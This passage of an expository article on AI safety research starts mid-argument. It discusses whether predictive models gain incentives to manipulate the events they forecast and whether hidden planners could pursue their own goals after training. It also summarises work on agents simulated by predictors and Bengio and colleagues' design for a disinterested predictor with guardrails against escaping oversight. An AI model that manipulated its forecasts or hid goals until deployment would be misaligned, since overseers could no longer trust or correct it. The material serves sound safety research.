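Retraining on data the system has influenced doesn't provide this credit, because each round treats the data as fixed. Selection can provide it. If the makers of the email program described earlier tried both closing phrases on live users and kept the one that matched more emails, they would be selecting for persuasion. Population-based training had a similar effect in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

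Some researchers doubt that losses and rewards differ in kind. A designer can make a reward detailed enough that its policy gradient matches the gradient of a predictive loss, as a reward of 1/p for a correct token does. What training favours therefore depends less on whether its signal is called a reward than on how much credit an output receives for its later results, which can vary by degree. Suppose training counted the later savings from the plea at a fraction κ of their full value. Training would favour the plea once 200κ exceeded 5.3, or when κ was above about 0.027. Training that gives very little credit for later results can therefore still favour an output if those results are large enough.

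### From a training signal to a goal

Even if training credits a system for making events predictable, the system may not come to seek predictability. A training signal changes a network's weights, and the network's later behavior depends on which computations those changes strengthen. Suppose developers reward a delivery robot each time it leaves a parcel on the right doorstep. The rewards strengthen the computations that led to the delivery, such as those for reading house numbers. If the robot had no computations about the reward itself, training could not strengthen them. The robot might then choose an unrewarded delivery over a reward without a delivery.

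Selecting systems that score well doesn't necessarily produce systems that want to score well, because it also selects for anything that reliably accompanies a high score. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but most animals pursue food, mates and safety rather than as many descendants as possible. Similarly, suppose an office assistant scores well because it recommends fixed working hours, which make its colleagues easier to predict. It might go on recommending fixed hours in another office where they make people harder to predict.

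The word "loss" can mean a calculation that runs during training or the formula behind it, but people also use it for the designers' aim or for something the trained system tries to lower. Evidence about the calculation isn't enough to establish what the system tries to do. Even a system that tries to lower its loss could be aiming for accurate predictions or for a low loss value stored in a computer's memory, and these aims would lead to very different behaviour.

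The objection is weaker for systems that plan. An agent that searches a learned model for actions with high predicted reward pursues reward, at least as the model estimates it. Language models also start reinforcement learning with some concept of reward, learned from their training text. Some of their reasoning may therefore concern reward early enough for training to strengthen it.

A predictor could also contain a planner that nobody designed. Predicting an engineer's decisions may require working out which decisions achieve the engineer's goals, and a general ability to plan could help with many prediction tasks. Some researchers fear that such a planner could have goals of its own, predict accurately throughout training, and act on those goals later. A predictor containing it would have the same training loss as a harmless one, so training would not select against the planner.

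Critics answer that many other behaviours fit the training data equally well. A system that predicted accurately during training and afterwards produced only error messages would also have a low loss. They also argue that gradient descent builds abilities gradually, so a half-formed planner would sometimes mistake training for real use and sacrifice accuracy to influence events, and the next update would weaken it. Both sides are making claims about which networks gradient descent tends to find, and argument alone can't settle that.

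Wang's collapsed agents behaved much as if they were seeking predictability, but their reward directly reinforced predictable actions, and a habit of repeating one command would explain their behaviour equally well. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* does not settle whether language models ever act as its examples suggest, and calls for experiments to find out. The commenter thought that the systems of the time did not act this way, although some neglected the more varied parts of their data.

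### Predictors that imitate agents

A predictor can also act towards a goal because its users have it imitate someone who has one. For example, a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can play chess by making the moves it predicts. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied models that are trained on records of agents and then asked to predict the next action in a successful attempt. They found that even a perfect predictor can make a poor agent, for two reasons.

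The first is hidden information. Suppose an expert trader always knows whether a share will rise or fall, but the records show only the trades and their profits. A model trained on these records learns that every trade makes money. When it imitates the expert, it buys or sells at random because the expert's information is missing from its data. Yet it predicts a profit each time, because it treats its own trade as evidence of what the expert would have known. Douglas and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion, a term from earlier work by Pedro Ortega and others.

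The second reason is that the model chooses each move as if its later moves will be as poor as those in its training data. In a game that Douglas and colleagues describe, the player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with diamonds and later choosing hearts always loses, and starting with hearts wins half the time whatever follows. If the training data come from random players, the chance of starting with diamonds and winning is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and the chance of starting with hearts and winning is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with hearts two thirds of the time, even though it would always choose diamonds again after starting with diamonds.

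Training the model on its own successful games corrects this. The share of games that start with diamonds rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, with the odds doubling each round. The model's chance of winning rises from 2/3 to 9/10 over the same rounds. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this leads to an optimal policy if the game has finitely many states, actions and steps, the reward is a win or loss at the end, and the model starts with some chance of taking every action.

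The researchers tested both problems on small transformers. One learned from experts who opened a padlock with 15 switches. The correct positions of ten switches never changed, while those of the other five varied and were known only to the experts. The researchers then trained the model further on its own attempts, with the failures labelled. The KL divergence between the model's predictions of success and the true probabilities fell from 1.39 to 0.18. But the model opened the lock only slightly more often, in 17.1% of attempts compared with 16.3%, so the extra training mainly corrected its predictions.

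Another model learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then played a random opponent by predicting the moves of a winner. With a draw counted as half a win, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. Under the theory, the model's predictions for winners and for players in general should also eventually agree. Over the two rounds, the gap between them fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63.

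These models pursued success at a game because their users asked for moves that lead to success. The experiments show how a predictor can become a better agent, but not that it comes to value predictability. The same process could produce an agent that seeks predictable results if developers kept only the attempts in which its predictions came true, as in the earlier example of the two rooms. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the flaws might be useful for safety, because developers could arrange the training data so that a capable model imitates agents that are mistaken about what they can control.

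### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A model that learns from human text may also imitate human goals, such as avoiding death, without its developers asking for this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method meant to avoid both imitated goals and incentives to influence events. The method builds on Scientist AI, a design Bengio and others proposed in 2025. The predictor should be able to forecast agents' actions and the effects of its own answers, without choosing its answers for those effects.

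The training data separate what happened from what people said. If a website publishes the claim that the Earth is flat, the data record only that it did so on a certain date. Whether the Earth is flat is a hidden variable whose probability the system has to infer. Measurements, program outputs and proofs can be entered as facts. Asking for the probability of a claim should then produce an estimate rather than an imitation of what a person would write. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements relevant to a question, and the predictor can estimate their probabilities and average over them.

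Training moves the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting distribution and a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of using the predictor's answers. The ban covers the objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions, so developers can't keep whichever version made the most accurate live forecasts. They can use results observed after release only by adding them to a larger dataset, as ordinary records, for a new training run.

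If developers obey the ban, it stops selection from restoring the credit. Compliance may be hard to guarantee across a whole organisation. For example, a company that abandoned a line of models because the models' public forecasts did badly would be selecting on consequences, and an auditor might find this harder to notice than a forbidden term in the loss.

The predictor still has to account for its own influence. For the concert forecast, a separate program called the scaffold would query the predictor for the probability of a sell-out given each figure the newspaper could publish, then look for a published figure that equals the resulting probability, which is 0.6. In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% all meet this condition, so the scaffold has to choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm.

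The scaffold also contains a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so doubling a risk from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69. The complete system therefore takes consequences into account, but in code that people can inspect.

Bengio and colleagues also define indifference to consequences mathematically. They consider every relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged, and require training to treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. The Bayesian posterior stays the same under such relabelling, but a partly trained predictor may change because its errors can be uneven.

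In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast sets the probability of a step to the right, which can be between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the point. To bring it to position 5, the predictor would forecast a 75% chance of a step to the right at both 4 and −4. A predictor that stays the same when left and right are swapped can't do this, because if it forecasts 75% at 4, it has to forecast 25% at −4.

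That symmetry still allows a predictor to steer the point towards 0 from both sides, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. On its own, the symmetry would also allow forecasts of 75% at every positive position and 25% at every negative one. Those steps would be easier to predict than steps after a 50% forecast, with an expected squared loss of 0.19 instead of 0.25. Other symmetries may exclude this pattern, but left-right symmetry alone does not make a predictor indifferent to predictability.

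### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider a harmful event chosen in advance, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They then group predictors into bands with similar training losses and define two quantities. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when networks have random initial weights. C is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. Their theorem states that at every step of training

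probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The bound holds because the dangerous fraction within each band is initially at most R and later at most C times its initial value. Each band's fraction is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over the bands. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The safety case therefore depends on whether C and R are small, and in practice no one can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

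They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If a single misunderstanding with a probability of 1% produced all 10,000 errors, the probability of harm would be 1%. The safety argument holds only if such shared errors are rare among predictors with similar losses.

The argument for a small C is that training without a signal about consequences does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that the optimiser rewards. R describes networks with random weights, and those with low loss may differ greatly from the low-loss networks that gradient descent finds, so C must also account for that difference. A planner hidden inside the predictor could cause coordinated errors, so the theorem limits this danger only to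 the extent that C and R are small.

The argument also assumes that the guardrail would work if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. Even then, small risks can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the increases added up, a risk of one in a million would become about 2%. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to divide a total risk limit among individual answers.

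They also give a simpler result that doesn't require a small C. If the predictor converges to the posterior with enough training, and using the posterior behind the guardrail is safe, then the trained system is safe in the limit. This result doesn't cover a predictor whose training stops earlier.

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so a hazard that the data don't reveal could go unnoticed. It does not cover misuse, errors caused by too little data or computation, training data chosen to cause harm, agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. A network might also contain knowledge that never appears in its verbal output. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly addresses this problem.

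Bengio and colleagues support their case with proofs and informal arguments, not experiments. They specify what converting raw text into records must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm. They propose testing the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by training many predictors, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it, because the search could have missed them.
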